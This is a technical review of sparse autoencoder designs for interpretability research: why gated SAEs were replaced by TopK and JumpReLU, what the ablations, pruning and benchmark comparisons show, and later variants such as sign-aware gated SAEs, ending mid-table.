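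The study also has limits that a larger sample would not fix. The team does not report the L0 of the SAEs they drew the latents from, so the two designs may not have been equally sparse. The sites included Gemma's layer 27, where most latents in many SAEs were dead. The raters also concentrated on the strongest activations and paid least attention to the weak ones, where a separate threshold should help most.

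Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that how interpretable people find a latent may be only weakly related to how useful it is for tasks such as steering the model's behaviour.

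## Is the gain only the removal of shrinkage?

Gated SAEs have almost no shrinkage, but this explains only a small part of their advantage. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the magnitudes of a baseline SAE and changed nothing else, most of the gap between it and a gated SAE remained. Several other differences could account for the rest:

- Better encoder directions would help the SAE choose the right latents for each input and measure their strength.
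- A better dictionary would need fewer directions to reconstruct the same activation vector.
- A separate threshold could turn off weak, spurious activations, which raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction.
- Training details such as the learning rate could favour gated SAEs for reasons unrelated to the design.

The learning rate complicates the results on Gemma and Pythia, but it can't explain the gap on GELU-1L, because both designs used the same rate there, 0.0003. The team ran its ablations and its test of corrected magnitudes on that model's MLP neurons.

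### Changing one part at a time

An ablation study changes one part of a method at a time to measure how much that part contributes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained three variants of the gated SAE and compared their frontiers with the original's.

| Change | Question it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The auxiliary loss also trains the decoder | Does it help to keep penalised activations away from the dictionary? | Worse |
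| No r_mag | Do the magnitudes need their own scale, or is a shift enough? | Slightly worse |
| Separate encoder matrices | Do shared directions hold the magnitude path back? | No gain, slightly worse |

Unfreezing the decoder made the SAE worse, and shrinkage probably doesn't explain why. The earlier argument that a converged gated SAE has γ = 1 doesn't use the gradient of W_dec, so it still applies if the auxiliary loss trains those weights. More likely, the dictionary adapts partly to shrunken activations and learns worse directions. But the effect depends on the rest of the loss, since freezing the decoder made little difference in the later norm-weighted version.

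Without r_mag, the gate and magnitude paths can differ only in their biases. The one-latent example suggests why removing r_mag hurt performance so little. The L1 penalty lowers every active latent by the same amount, λ/2, and b_mag can add that amount back without rescaling. Rescaling should matter only where overlapping features or noise have also changed the lengths of the encoder rows.

Separate matrices would stop the penalty from acting on the magnitude path's weights. This should have helped if the penalty's influence on the shared directions had been substantially reducing accuracy. It may not have helped because it also stops the main reconstruction error from training W_gate through the magnitude path, leaving only the penalised task to train the gate's directions.

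The paper's ablations do not fully support its conclusion that "every key part of the Gated SAE methodology was necessary for strong performance". Removing r_mag made only a slight difference, and the curves have no error bars, so the two small effects could be noise. None of the variants removed the step function or the auxiliary loss. The conference version reports only the same three ablations as the preprint.

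### Correcting only the magnitudes

The team called its test of corrected magnitudes "baseline + rescale & shift". It has three steps:

1. Train a baseline SAE with the L1 penalty.
2. Freeze all its weights, and use its encoder as the gate.
3. Learn a new scale and a new bias for each latent's magnitude.

If z_i is the frozen encoder's pre-activation for latent i and w_i is its encoder row, the corrected activation is

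1[z_i > 0] · ReLU(exp(r_i) w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i)

Only r_i and b_i can change. The corrected SAE has the same formula as a gated SAE with shared directions, but it keeps the directions that baseline training produced. Wright and Sharkey's repair also rescaled each latent, but it did not give each one a separate shift.

In the one-latent example, the new bias alone would undo the shrinkage, because it can add back the λ/2 that the penalty subtracts. If this constant subtraction were the baseline's only fault, the corrected SAE should perform as well as the gated one.

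Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that removing the shrinkage improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered only a little. Rohin Shah said in the comments on their announcement that this is because the L1 penalty introduces many biases, and shrinkage is only one of them.

The baseline in this test had the same width as the gated SAE, so a difference in width can't explain the gap between them. The main comparison used wider baselines and had a smaller gap, so the same improvement would be a larger share of that gap.

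Gao and colleagues provide independent evidence by refitting the activations of trained SAEs. Refitting is more flexible than rescaling and shifting because the correction can differ from one input to the next. It clearly improved both the reconstructions and the language model's predictions, but closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs. Although they did not make this comparison with gated SAEs, the result shows that better magnitudes alone are not enough for ReLU SAEs to match TopK SAEs, which are trained without an L1 penalty.

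Rajamanoharan and colleagues infer that the rest of the gated SAE's advantage comes from better encoder and decoder directions. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because freezing the encoder also fixes the level at which each latent switches on, so the corrected SAE keeps nearly all the baseline's weak activations. A gated SAE can raise a latent's threshold without lowering its magnitude, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

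### Comparing the dictionaries alone

To compare dictionaries without the influence of their encoders, the team discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to choose latents. For a trained decoder and a target of k active latents, the task is to find weights α that minimise

‖(x − b_dec) − W_dec α‖₂²

with no negative weights and no more than k weights above zero. An exact solution is impractical for a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of directions. The team therefore used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that Blumensath and Davies published in 2008. For each input, it works roughly as follows:

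1. Start with the whole centred input as the residual, the part that still needs reconstructing.
2. Add the decoder direction with the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Adjust the weights of all the directions chosen so far to reduce the squared error.
4. Recompute the residual, and repeat until k directions are active.

Gradient pursuit is greedy because it takes the best-looking direction at each step without checking every combination. In step 3, it approximates the best weights, which an older method, orthogonal matching pursuit, finds exactly. The approximation needs nothing more complicated than matrix multiplication, so the team could run gradient pursuit on the same chips as the language model. The result is not guaranteed to be optimal, but the team treated it as a practical upper limit on what an encoder could achieve with a given dictionary.

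The search can use any target sparsity k, so a single dictionary produces a frontier of loss recovered against sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated dictionaries had a "small but real advantage" in loss recovered at most target sparsities. This supports the idea that gated training produces better dictionaries.

But the best gated dictionary was only marginally ahead of the best baseline dictionary. The gated dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 20 (a figure caption in the paper gives about 30), and the baseline dictionary came from one with an L0 of about 99.

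The baseline dictionary from the SAE with an L0 of about 99 did well even when the search could use far fewer latents. In general, a dictionary trained at an L0 of around 100 was better for a target of 10 than one trained at around 10. Training at a high L0 uses a smaller λ, and this may explain the result, because a weaker penalty pushes the SAE less toward directions that blend features. The team also suggests that L0 may overstate how many latents a baseline relies on, because it counts many very weak activations.

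The results therefore suggest that a baseline can learn a good dictionary, but only with a weak L1 penalty, and that its encoder then activates too many latents. Gated training can produce a similar dictionary with an encoder that activates only a few latents.

Gated SAE encoders also made better use of the available directions. Their results were closer to the search's than the baseline encoders' results were, even after the baseline's magnitudes were corrected. Since the best dictionaries differed only slightly, this suggests that much of the gated SAE's advantage comes from how its encoder selects latents. The tests can't show exactly how much comes from the encoder and how much from the dictionary, because a better dictionary may also make encoding easier.

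A high score in this test does not mean that a dictionary contains the language model's real features. Suppose an input is again made of two perpendicular features at strengths 1 and 2, and the dictionary contains both features and the diagonal between them. The dot products with the input are 1, 2 and 2.12, so the greedy search picks the diagonal first. Adding the stronger feature then gives a perfect reconstruction with two latents, even though one of them blends the two features.

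### Would pruning the baseline close the gap?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that pruning might narrow the gap. Pruning takes a trained baseline and sets every activation below some threshold to zero, leaving the others unchanged. Lowering the encoder's bias instead would also weaken the activations that remain.

To see how pruning differs from correcting the magnitudes, suppose an input contains two features with perpendicular directions, at strengths 0.6 and 3, and a baseline SAE has learned both directions correctly.

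| SAE | Output for 0.6 | Output for 3 | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, λ = 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Baseline, λ = 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.78 |
| λ = 1, magnitudes corrected | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| λ = 1, pruned below 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| λ = 1, pruned and corrected | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.36 |

Increasing the penalty turns off the weak latent but also weakens the strong one. Pruning also turns off the weak latent, but increases the error less. Pruning and correcting together halve the number of active latents and still give a lower error than the original baseline. The directions haven't changed, so a better threshold could produce a gain that the "rescale & shift" test would miss.

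Pruning seems to add little error here partly because of shrinkage. The weak latent outputs only 0.1 for a feature of strength 0.6, so turning it off adds just 0.11 to the squared error. After its output is corrected to 0.6, turning it off adds 0.36. If the weak activation were spurious, with no feature in that direction, pruning would reduce the error.

Gao and colleagues tested pruning on real SAEs in June 2024. After training, they replaced the ReLU with either a JumpReLU with a fixed threshold or a rule that kept only the k largest activations. For SAEs trained with a ReLU, the two methods gave almost the same squared error at each L0. Training with a weak L1 penalty and then pruning was sometimes better than using a stronger penalty to reach a similar L0. They credit Nanda and colleagues with independently finding the same thing that year.

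This supports the pruning objection and agrees with the gradient-pursuit results. In both cases, an SAE trained with a weak penalty did better once another method made its activations sparse. But Gao and colleagues compared the pruned SAEs with other ReLU SAEs and found an improvement only in some cases, so their result does not show how much pruning would reduce the gated SAE's lead.

Glen Taggart developed ProLU, an activation function similar to JumpReLU with a threshold learned during training, at about the same time as the gated SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite his early improvements and note that his method did not address the problems of the L1 penalty. In tests by Gao and colleagues, ProLU beat the ReLU baseline but did not do as well as the gated SAE. A threshold therefore seems to help by itself, though ProLU needs an approximate gradient to train the threshold, and this may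 have limited its performance.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the announcement by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, said he had tried a smooth activation function with a gradual cutoff and did not think his results were as clearly better. This is weak evidence against the threshold explanation, because he gave no figures and his function never switches a latent off completely.

A more direct test would prune a baseline SAE, correct the magnitudes of the remaining latents, and compare it with a gated SAE of the same width and L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested only the correction, without pruning. The pruned and corrected SAE would have both of the gated encoder's main advantages, a separate threshold and unbiased magnitudes, but would keep the baseline's directions. If it still did worse, the case that the gated SAE learns better directions would be much stronger.

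## Why did TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders replace gated ones?

During training, a gated SAE learns when each latent should fire by making an extra reconstruction under a sparsity penalty. The finished SAE doesn't use this reconstruction. Gated SAEs were released in April 2024, and within three months two new designs had removed the need for the extra step. TopK SAEs, from OpenAI, keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. JumpReLU SAEs, from the same Google DeepMind team that built the gated SAE, learn a threshold for each latent and directly penalise the number of active latents (L0). In published comparisons, both designs reconstruct activation vectors about as well as gated SAEs or better, and both are simpler to train.

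### TopK keeps the strongest latents

The encoder that Gao and colleagues proposed for language models in June 2024 is

f(x) = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

TopK leaves the k largest pre-activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The idea comes from the k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey (2013). The decoder is the usual one, and the main loss is just the squared error:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖₂²

A TopK autoencoder has exactly k active latents on every input, so its loss needs no sparsity penalty. A pre-activation's rank determines whether its latent fires, and its value determines how strongly. A pre-activation of 2 produces an output of 2 whether the weakest latent kept is at 0.5 or 1.9, so a high cut-off doesn't reduce the values that pass it.

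Selection has no useful gradient in a TopK SAE either, because a latent that narrowly misses the top k outputs zero and gets no gradient from that input. This matters less than in a gated SAE, where training also has to determine how often the gates open. In a TopK SAE, the number of selected latents is set in advance, so training only has to make those latents useful.

However, a latent that never reaches the top k stops learning and becomes "dead". To counter this, Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. For each input, AuxK trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error left by the main reconstruction. Only 7% of the latents in their SAE with 16 million latents were dead at the end of training. So TopK training does include an auxiliary loss, but this loss revives dead latents and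 doesn't set the sparsity.

Researchers also find it convenient to choose L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, they have to train SAEs with several values of λ to find one that gives the L0 they want.

One drawback of TopK is that every token gets k latents, however simple or complicated its activation vector is. Gao and colleagues consider this probably suboptimal. Their SAEs also adapted too closely to the k used in training. When the researchers allowed more active latents after training, reconstruction improved slightly and then became substantially worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss, with 4k active latents and a weight of 1/8, solved this but made reconstruction slightly worse at k.

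### BatchTopK lets the number vary

BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest pre-activations across a batch of b inputs, so k is the average number of active latents per input, and some inputs can have more than others (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*). The example below shows which values each function keeps for three inputs and four latents.

| Pre-activations | TopK, k = 2 | BatchTopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, threshold 1 |
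|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1.5, 0.7, 0.2 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.6 | none | none |
| 3, 2.5, 1.5, 1.2 | 3, 2.5 | all four | all four |

TopK keeps two weak activations on the second input and discards two stronger ones on the third. BatchTopK keeps the six largest activations in the batch, which in this example are also the ones that pass a threshold of 1.

During training, whether a latent fires on one input therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch. This dependence would be awkward after training, so researchers convert the trained SAE to a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold for all latents.

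### JumpReLU learns the threshold directly

A JumpReLU SAE computes the same function as a gated SAE with shared directions, including a threshold θ for each latent, so the difference is in the training. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents. This penalty gives no reason to shrink activations, but neither term provides a gradient for θ. The team solved this with a straight-through estimator, a method that computes a function normally but substitutes a different derivative when calculating gradients.

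Suppose one latent already has the right direction and an input has strength g along it, so that the pre-activation z equals g.

1. **The loss on one input is flat.** If g is above θ, the reconstruction is exact and the loss is λ. If g is below θ, the latent is off and the loss is g². Raising θ from 0.80 to 0.81 changes the loss only if g lies between those two values, so for almost every input the slope is zero.

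2. **The expected loss is not flat.** Across all inputs, a few do lie between 0.80 and 0.81. If p(θ) is the probability density of pre-activations at θ, raising θ by a small amount δ turns the latent off on a fraction p(θ)δ of inputs. Each of these adds θ² to the squared error and saves λ, so the slope of the expected loss is (θ² − λ)p(θ).

3. **A window around θ provides an estimate.** A batch will almost never contain an input exactly at the threshold. The team therefore uses every input whose pre-activation falls within a window of width ε centred on θ. If a batch of N inputs has n in the window, n/(Nε) estimates the density. This is a form of kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method.

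4. **A substitute derivative puts the estimate into training.** The SAE still uses the real jump to compute its output. When calculating gradients, the program treats the step function as a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 across the window, with a slope of 1/ε. The chain rule then gives the estimate from step 3 automatically.

The slope in step 2 is zero at θ = √λ, which is the hard-thresholding rule for a fixed cost per active latent. With many overlapping latents, the slope for one of them becomes

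(E[2θ d · (x − x̂) | z = θ] − λ) p(θ)

where d is the latent's decoder direction and x̂ counts the latent as half active at the threshold. The batch estimate is the sum of 2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ over the inputs in the window, divided by Nε.

For example, suppose λ = 1, θ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, and 20 of the 1,000 inputs in a batch fall in the window, half just below the threshold and half just above. For simplicity, we treat all their strengths as 0.8. The latent is off for the ten inputs below the threshold, which leaves an error of 0.8 along d, so each contributes 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.28. It reconstructs the ten inputs above exactly, so each contributes −1. The total is −7.2, and dividing by 1,000 × 0.1 gives −0.072. The formula in step 2 gives the same answer: the density is 0.2, and (0.64 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.072. The slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the threshold towards its best value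 of 1.

Widening the window makes the estimate less noisy, because the window contains more inputs, but also more biased, because some of those inputs are far from the threshold. The team used ε = 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1. Replacing the rectangular window with a smoother shape made little difference.

Under the JumpReLU loss, the sparsity penalty changes only the thresholds, while the encoder directions, biases and decoder learn from reconstruction error alone. A gated SAE achieves only part of this separation, because its penalty also changes the encoder directions that the gate and magnitude paths share. In a JumpReLU SAE, the thresholds still influence the directions indirectly by determining which latents are active.

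The method also works with other losses. The DeepMind team replaced the penalty with λ(‖f(x)‖₀/L − 1)², where L is a target L0, and trained SAEs whose L0 was close to the target. This gives JumpReLU SAEs much of the direct control over sparsity that TopK SAEs have.

### ProLU

Taggart's ProLU, the similar design from April 2024, outputs the pre-activation m if both m and m + b are positive, so a negative bias b sets a threshold at −b. Since b has no gradient either, Taggart tried two substitute gradients. When the latent is active, one equals 1, as for the bias of an ordinary ReLU, and the other, which he derived from a different straight-through estimator, equals m.

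Neither substitute concentrates on inputs near the threshold. An input far above the threshold affects b at least as much as one just above it, even though a small change in b would not change the far input's output. This weakness and the L1 penalty that ProLU SAEs kept could both help explain why ProLU SAEs did worse than gated and TopK SAEs in OpenAI's tests. The DeepMind team left ProLU out of its own comparison because of that result.

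### Deriving the activation functions from their penalties

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from a single problem. For a dictionary D and a bias b, sparse coding looks for the activations v that minimise

½‖x − (Dv + b)‖₂² + λR(v)

where R is some measure of how far v is from sparse. One way to solve this is the proximal gradient method, which alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and applying the penalty. Starting from zero, the first step compares the input with every direction, giving u = Dᵀ(x − b). It then replaces u with the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖₂² + λR(v). If the activations can't be negative, the choice of R determines the function that turns u into v.

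| Penalty or limit | Resulting function |
|---|---|
| L1: the sum of the activations | ReLU(u − λ) |
| L0: the number of active latents | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
| At most k active latents | TopK |

The JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ) here and √λ in the earlier example because this problem multiplies the squared error by ½. An SAE's encoder learns weights and biases to use in place of Dᵀ and −Dᵀb.

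Zhu and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU. It explains the shape of each function well, but it covers only one step of an iterative method, which is a rough solution when directions overlap. It can't by itself predict how well a trained SAE will perform. (They go on to propose AbsTopK, a version of TopK that also keeps strongly negative activations.)

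The gated SAE's encoder computes the kind of function that suits an L0 penalty, but its gate learns from a reconstruction loss with an L1 penalty. JumpReLU training uses an L0 penalty with the same kind of function.

### OpenAI's comparison

Gao and colleagues compared TopK, gated, ProLU and ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, at layer 8. They reported two results about gated SAEs:

- With 32,768 latents, TopK had a better trade-off between squared error and L0 than ReLU and ProLU, and was "comparable to Gated".
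- With 131,072 latents, TopK had the best trade-off between L0 and the increase in the language model's loss.

Gao and colleagues concluded that TopK performed best overall. The version they published at ICLR in 2025 contains the same two results and conclusion.

The results are compatible because they use different measures and widths. TopK's advantage over earlier designs was generally greater on the language model's loss than on squared error. At an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs also damaged the model's predictions less than other SAEs with the same squared error. This suggests less of TopK's remaining error was in the parts of the activation vector that the model uses.

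The comparison shows results only as curves, so it doesn't give an exact figure for TopK's lead over gated SAEs. The evidence that TopK outperforms ReLU is stronger. TopK's advantage over ReLU in squared error grew with the number of latents. Simple token patterns also explained TopK latents better, capturing over 1.5 times as much of their activity as they did for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

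### DeepMind's comparison

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs on the Gemma 2 9B base model. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. They then replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's loss rose over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

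At any given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed more faithfully than gated ones. They did at least as well as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better. The comparison included gated SAEs trained with the original loss and with the norm-weighted version, so the result doesn't depend on the original loss's trouble with dead latents.

In April, the team had given extra latents to its baselines, which took less compute than gated SAEs. In the JumpReLU comparison, all the designs had the same width, so JumpReLU beat the gated SAEs without extra latents.

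There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the improvement. The team trained all the SAEs with one learning rate, much lower than the one used for gated SAEs in April, and doesn't report tuning it separately for each design. The published results also cover only one language model, although the team says preliminary tests on Pythia models gave very similar results.

The designs differ more clearly in what they require during training.

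| | Gated | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the sparsity | λ | k | λ |
| Auxiliary loss | Trains the gate | Revives dead latents | None |
| Main extra computation | Second pass through the decoder | Finding the k largest pre-activations | None |
| Additional settings | Resampling schedule, in the original version | Number of dead latents used in AuxK | Window width and starting threshold |

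Finding the k largest of 131,000 pre-activations is slow, so the team used an approximate method, which gave similar results. Both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without resampling. The team describes JumpReLU as "a mild improvement over prevailing SAE training methodologies", which fits the evidence. The gain in fidelity was modest but useful, and training was simpler.

### Are the successors' latents as easy to interpret?

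The DeepMind team repeated its human rating study with all three designs. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings. The SAEs covered every combination of design, layer and site, with L0s near 20, 75 and 150, so this time the designs were about equally sparse. Raters saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and judged whether the latent mostly represented a single concept. Their answers were distributed similarly for all three designs.

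The team also used a language model, Gemini Flash, to rate 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The model wrote an explanation of each latent from passages on which it fired, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, but the difference was much smaller than the spread of scores within each design. A JumpReLU SAE with random weights scored much worse than the trained SAEs, but clearly above zero.

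This test is lenient because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation. An explanation can fit those passages without fitting new text.

### Latents that fire very often

Gated SAEs did better than JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on one measure, in that fewer of their latents fired on over 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these latents tend to be harder to interpret, although less so in sparser SAEs. They cite an Anthropic comparison from June 2024 that had already found the same difference between TopK and gated SAEs.

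Whether Gated SAEs have fewer frequently firing latents depends on the threshold for "frequent". They had about as many latents firing on over 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0. At an L0 of about 70, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a small, separate group of very frequent latents. Gated SAEs had no such group, but had extra latents firing on between 1% and 10% of tokens.

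The penalties probably explain this. An L1 penalty is ten times as large for a latent with an average strength of 10 as for one with an average strength of 1 that fires equally often. An L0 penalty is the same for both, and in a TopK SAE each takes one of the k places. Both newer designs therefore discourage strong latents that fire constantly less than an L1 penalty does. Anthropic's results with the tanh penalty, which also increases little with greater strength, support this explanation.

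Latents that fire on at least 10% of tokens are rare but could still matter. Even in the SAEs with the highest L0, they made up less than 0.06% of the total, or at most 78 of 131,072. But fewer than 100 latents were active on an average token in those SAEs, and 78 such latents would account for at least 7.8 of them.

The rating studies were very unlikely to detect the problem. Human raters saw 135 JumpReLU latents, and if 0.06% of latents are very frequent, the expected number in that sample is less than 0.1. The similar average ratings are therefore little evidence about very frequent latents.

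The frequent latents, which people find less useful, may also contribute to JumpReLU's better reconstructions. The team suggests that changing the loss to discourage them might push JumpReLU's results back towards those of gated SAEs, which could already be close to the best possible without such latents. They did not test this.

### What researchers use now

The organisations that developed the new designs used them in their own releases. OpenAI published a set of TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small with its paper. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and it used JumpReLU again for Gemma Scope 2. In 2025, Anthropic published its own procedure for training JumpReLU SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso follow.

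*SAEBench* provides a broader comparison than either company's study. Its researchers trained seven designs with a shared codebase on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For the widest SAEs on Gemma, loss recovered at an L0 below 100 put the designs in this order:

1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka, a BatchTopK variant that learns several nested dictionaries of increasing size
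6. P-anneal, a ReLU design whose penalty moves from L1 towards L0 during training
7. ReLU

Gated SAEs again did worse than both successors, but TopK did better than JumpReLU, the reverse of DeepMind's result. The order of those two may depend on the set-up, since the two studies used different language models and widths, and *SAEBench* trained each SAE on 500 million tokens instead of 8 billion. Between L0s of 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, except that P-anneal and ReLU remained worse.

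The ranking also changed on other measures. P-anneal consistently beat gated SAEs on feature absorption, a fault in which a latent for a general concept stops firing where a more specific latent covers it. A latent for words beginning with S, for example, might not fire on "short" because the latent for "short" already includes that information. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures despite coming fifth on loss recovered. The March 2025 *SAEBench* summary reported that TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, gated and JumpReLU SAEs were often difficult to tell apart.

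*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* concludes that researchers should stop using two of those measures, which test whether removing a few latents affects only the intended concept. It also finds that the others vary more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed. Small differences on these tests are therefore weak evidence that gated SAEs are better or worse than their successors.

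By 2026, researchers could leave gated SAEs out of a comparison of leading designs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on BatchTopK and JumpReLU because of their popularity and their results on *SAEBench*, and cites the gated SAE only among other variants. It compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder directions stay random or close to random. These versions performed nearly as well as the trained SAEs on several standard tests.

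An SAE that reconstructs activations better does not necessarily find truer features, because it can reduce its error by mixing correlated features. In a toy model by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an SAE with mixed directions had a squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features of varying frequency. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

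## Where are gated autoencoders still used, and how have they been changed?

Researchers still train gated SAEs, usually to compare them with other designs and sometimes as the basis for a new one. Some of this work is on image models, where an encoder turns a picture into vectors. One of these vectors, the class token, summarises the whole picture, and an SAE can decompose it as it would an activation vector from a language model.

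### X-rays and photographs

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, built a system called SAE-Rad that writes radiology reports. It works in three steps:

1. The team trains a gated SAE on the class tokens of an image encoder that has already learned from radiology images.
2. For each latent, a language model reads the radiologists' reports on the images that activate it most strongly, and writes a short description of the latent.
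3. For a new X-ray, the system selects the latents whose activations exceed a threshold, and a language model combines their descriptions into the findings section of a report.

SAE-Rad avoids fine-tuning a large model. On the MIMIC-CXR dataset of chest X-rays, its scores on radiology-specific measures were competitive with those of state-of-the-art systems, and it needed much less computation to train.

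The team chose a gated encoder because of shrinkage, and noted that rescaling does not necessarily correct it. They also changed the design in four ways. The column lengths are free, the penalty is weighted, and the decoder in the auxiliary loss is trainable, as in the norm-weighted gated SAE from *Jumping Ahead*. The encoder also no longer subtracts b_dec.

Unfreezing the decoder weakens the argument that a converged gated SAE has γ = 1, because that argument requires the main reconstruction error to average zero. In SAE-Rad, the auxiliary loss also trains b_dec, so b_dec converges to a compromise between the full-strength reconstruction and the shrunken one, and the main error may not average zero.

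On their dataset, Abdulaal and colleagues found that this SAE had a lower L0 and a lower squared error than a ReLU SAE with the same norm-weighted penalty. This result supports choosing a gated encoder over a ReLU one, but not over TopK or JumpReLU.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs on the class embeddings of three image encoders (DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet), using 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They tried seven sparsity settings and widths of 8, 16 and 32 times the input size. They then trained a linear classifier on the SAE activations and tested it on new photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult images.

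The type of SAE made little difference to classification accuracy. TopK SAEs did well at reconstructing images unlike those in training. A linear classifier may be a weak test of the gated design, because it learns its own weight for each latent and can partly correct for shrinkage.

Olson and colleagues trained their SAEs with the open-source library SAELens, so researchers do not have to write a gated SAE from scratch. More recently, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared gated SAEs with four other designs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and published their code and trained SAEs.

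### One latent for two opposite directions

The largest change to the gated design allows latents to be negative. In an ordinary gated SAE, a latent can add its decoder direction d to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it. If "pressure too high" lies along d and "pressure too low" along −d, the SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder columns.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by a team at Amazon Web Services, uses one latent for both. Its encoder projects the centred input onto the latent's own decoder direction, and the gate rescales and shifts the result:

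t = d · (x − b_dec)

π = αt + β

The latent has two thresholds, δ₊ and δ₋, with a dead zone between −δ₋ and δ₊ where its output is zero. Outside the dead zone, a separate magnitude path determines the output:

- if π > δ₊, the output is ReLU(g₊t + b_mag)
- if π < −δ₋, the output is −ReLU(−g₋t + b_mag)

The example below sets α, g₊, g₋ and both thresholds to 1, and β and b_mag to 0. The ordinary gated latents also have a threshold of 1.

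| Projection on d | Gated latent for d | Gated latent for −d | Sign-aware latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The sign-aware latent contributes the same amount to the reconstruction as the two gated latents together.

The loss has the same three parts as the original gated loss, with the penalty and the auxiliary loss adapted to two sides. The penalty on each latent is

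λ[ReLU(π − δ₊) + ReLU(−π − δ₋)]

so it is zero in the dead zone and grows with distance outside it. The auxiliary loss reconstructs x through a frozen decoder from the signed values ReLU(π − δ₊) − ReLU(−π − δ₋). For a single latent with the right direction, an auxiliary weight of 1 and β = 0, the best gate has α = 1 and both thresholds at λ/2. This is soft thresholding on both sides of zero, but as in the original design, the output does not use the shrunken values.

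The new design also separates detection from estimation more completely than the original. The Amazon team blocks the gradients of the penalty and the auxiliary loss from reaching the directions d, so only the main reconstruction loss trains them. But the encoder has to use the decoder's directions, so the design loses the reduction in interference that Bricken and colleagues saw with untied weights.

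The width this saves depends on the fraction p of features that come in opposite pairs, because the SAE needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents. Each latent has three extra parameters, so for activation vectors with 2,048 entries, the total parameter count falls once p exceeds about 0.29%. The value of p is unknown. The team found that between 4% and 77% of trained latents fire often enough on both sides to calibrate each side. They acknowledge that this is neither an upper nor a lower bound on p, since two unrelated features can share a latent.

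In a test on artificial data with 128 signed directions, a sign-aware SAE needed half as many latents as a gated SAE to reach almost the same squared error. Its error was 0.009963 with 128 latents, compared with 0.009956 for a gated SAE with 256 and 0.012981 for a gated SAE with 128. Allowing negative activations did not remove shrinkage by itself. A signed SAE that used soft thresholding instead of a gate had an error of 0.011087, and its activations were too weak by a factor of about 1.25.

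### Half the width on real models

The team then tested the design on two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, at the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream of a middle layer. They trained each SAE with three random seeds. They mainly compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents to a gated SAE with 32,768, both at an L0 of 64. R² is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains.

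| Model and site | R², against gated at double width | Dead latents, against gated at double width | R², against gated at equal width | Dead latents, against gated at equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −73.5 points | +0.017 | −47.6 points |
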